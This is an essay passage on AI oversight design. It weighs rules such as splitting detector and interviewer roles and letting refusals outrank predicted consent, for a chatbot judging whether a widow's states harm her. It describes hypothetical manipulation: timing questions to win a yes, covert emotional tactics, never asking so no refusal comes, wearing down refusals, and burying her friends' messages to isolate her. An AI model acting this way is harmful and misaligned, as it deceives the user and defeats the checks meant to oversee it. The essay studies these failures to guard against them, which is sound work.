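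Dividing the roles achieves little if they all use the same model. If two reviewers each miss 20% of loaded questions and their errors are independent, only 4% will get past both, but two copies of one model might miss the same 20%. A detector that shares the interviewer's model can also predict how the interview will go. It could refer the widow on an evening when she is likely to say yes, so the timing has to follow a schedule that the detector doesn't control.

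A shared incentive can be a problem even when the models are different. *CogManip* (2026) tested how language models behaved when given extra goals, such as steering a user towards an option or making the user more dependent. DeepSeek-V3.2 shifted towards covert emotional tactics, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed. If a company rewards its detector and its interviewer for meeting the same target, some models might therefore bias the interview without exchanging any messages.

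Dividing the work also exposes the widow's private conversations to more people or systems, and she may be less candid with a stranger reading from a script. She keeps talking to the chatbot between the flag and the interview, so it can still influence her answer unless its reward is independent of the result.

### What a yes or a no may do

Developers can also limit the consequences of an answer. One rule would let endorsement remove states from the list of harms but never add them. Another would give a person's actual refusal priority over any prediction that they would agree. The check could still fail in both ways under either rule.

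| Rule | What it blocks | False yes that remains | False no that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement can only remove harms | Persuading people that states outside the list harm them | A wrong yes about a state already on the list | Persuading people to dismiss a real harm, or a harm nobody listed |
| A refusal outranks a predicted yes | Overriding a person because a model expects her to agree | Never asking her, or influencing her until she agrees | Denials from people who would ratify on reflection |

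The first rule needs a list of harms that the system didn't write. Suppose clinicians and users agree on a list that includes social withdrawal but excludes quiet evenings at home. A system rewarded for relieving listed harms then can't get more reward by persuading people that their quiet evenings are lonely. Better detection may find more cases, but it can't add new kinds of harm to the list. The system could still classify a quiet evening as withdrawal, so people outside it have to set the definitions and check how it applies them.

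The drawback is that the list will omit some real harms. For example, a woman might realise that nightly horoscope readings, which nobody thought to list, have taken over her life. She can still ask for help, and the system can grant her request without judging that she is being harmed, though it might also have prompted that request.

The system's incentives also depend on whether a listed state counts as harm before the person is asked about it. If it counts until she rejects it, the system gains nothing when she confirms it and may avoid asking because she might reject it. If it counts only once she endorses it, as the endorsement check requires, the system still has a reason to seek her endorsement.

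The second rule is meant for a machine that is too certain to be corrected. When the widow writes "please stop", the chatbot must stop, even if it predicts with 99% confidence that on reflection she would agree to it continuing. An optimiser could get round this rule by never asking her, as one of Armstrong's agents did when it expected an unwelcome answer from its parents. Requiring actual permission for intrusive steps prevents this for those steps, but not for subtler changes in how the chatbot talks to her.

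The developer must also define what counts as a refusal. A system inclined to continue may treat "not tonight" as permission to try tomorrow, so unclear answers should count as refusals. How long a refusal should last is harder to decide. A chatbot that benefits from the widow's attachment needs to obtain a permanent refusal only once, while one that benefits from a yes can wear her down if refusals expire overnight. A fixed period of perhaps three months, which only she can cut short, would reduce both problems. The man planning his restaurant would still refuse help while elated, so the exceptions for emergencies and lost capacity remain necessary.

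Both rules make it easier to leave people alone, as does requiring unanimous approval from a person's possible selves. They are most useful against a system that gains from finding harm, but do little to prevent false noes at a company that earns more when people talk to its chatbot longer. The company could have an independent interviewer follow up with a random sample of people who refused, chosen from those who had agreed beforehand to be contacted. If many of them changed their answers after a few weeks away from the chatbot, the original refusals would deserve less trust.

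### When the system also controls her surroundings

All these safeguards are weaker if the system controls more than the conversation. Suppose the widow's chatbot also runs her phone, sorting her messages and screening her calls. It starts placing messages from the choir below advertisements, so she replies late or not at all, and by February the altos have stopped writing. When an independent interviewer asks whether her withdrawal is harming her, she correctly says that it is.

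Her values haven't changed, so a limit on changes to her preferences wouldn't be triggered. She is right that her friends have stopped writing, so she may not have formed any new false beliefs. If she had recorded her views in advance, she might well have written that losing her friends would be bad for her. Waiting only gives them more time to drift away. Withdrawal is already on the list of harms, and she hasn't refused anything. Kanwal and Tran's requirement to preserve options might count against the system, because she now has fewer people to turn to, but the requirement is weaker when the system is confident about what she wants.

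A path-specific objective would remove the incentive only if the developer treated her verdict, as well as her values, as delicate. The system would then have to estimate what she would have said if her messages had reached her normally.

The reflection conditions offer some protection because they require her to know how her state came about and the system's part in it. If she learned about the hidden messages, she would probably still call her withdrawal harmful, but she might refuse any help from the chatbot that caused it. That disclosure is reliable only if someone other than the system keeps the record. She could also look for information elsewhere, but if the same assistant selects her search results, it controls that source too.

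The same control can also lead her to answer no when the true answer is yes. An assistant that orders her shopping, finds her films and talks to her whenever it is quiet could make her so comfortable that she never notices she misses anyone.

The most direct precaution is to keep a system that benefits from harm judgments away from people's messages, calls and search results. A company that wants one assistant to do everything could instead switch off message sorting for a random group of users and compare them with the rest. If 12% of people with the sorting became withdrawn and only 8% of those without it did, the sorting would have caused at least a third of the cases in the first group, though the figures wouldn't show which ones.
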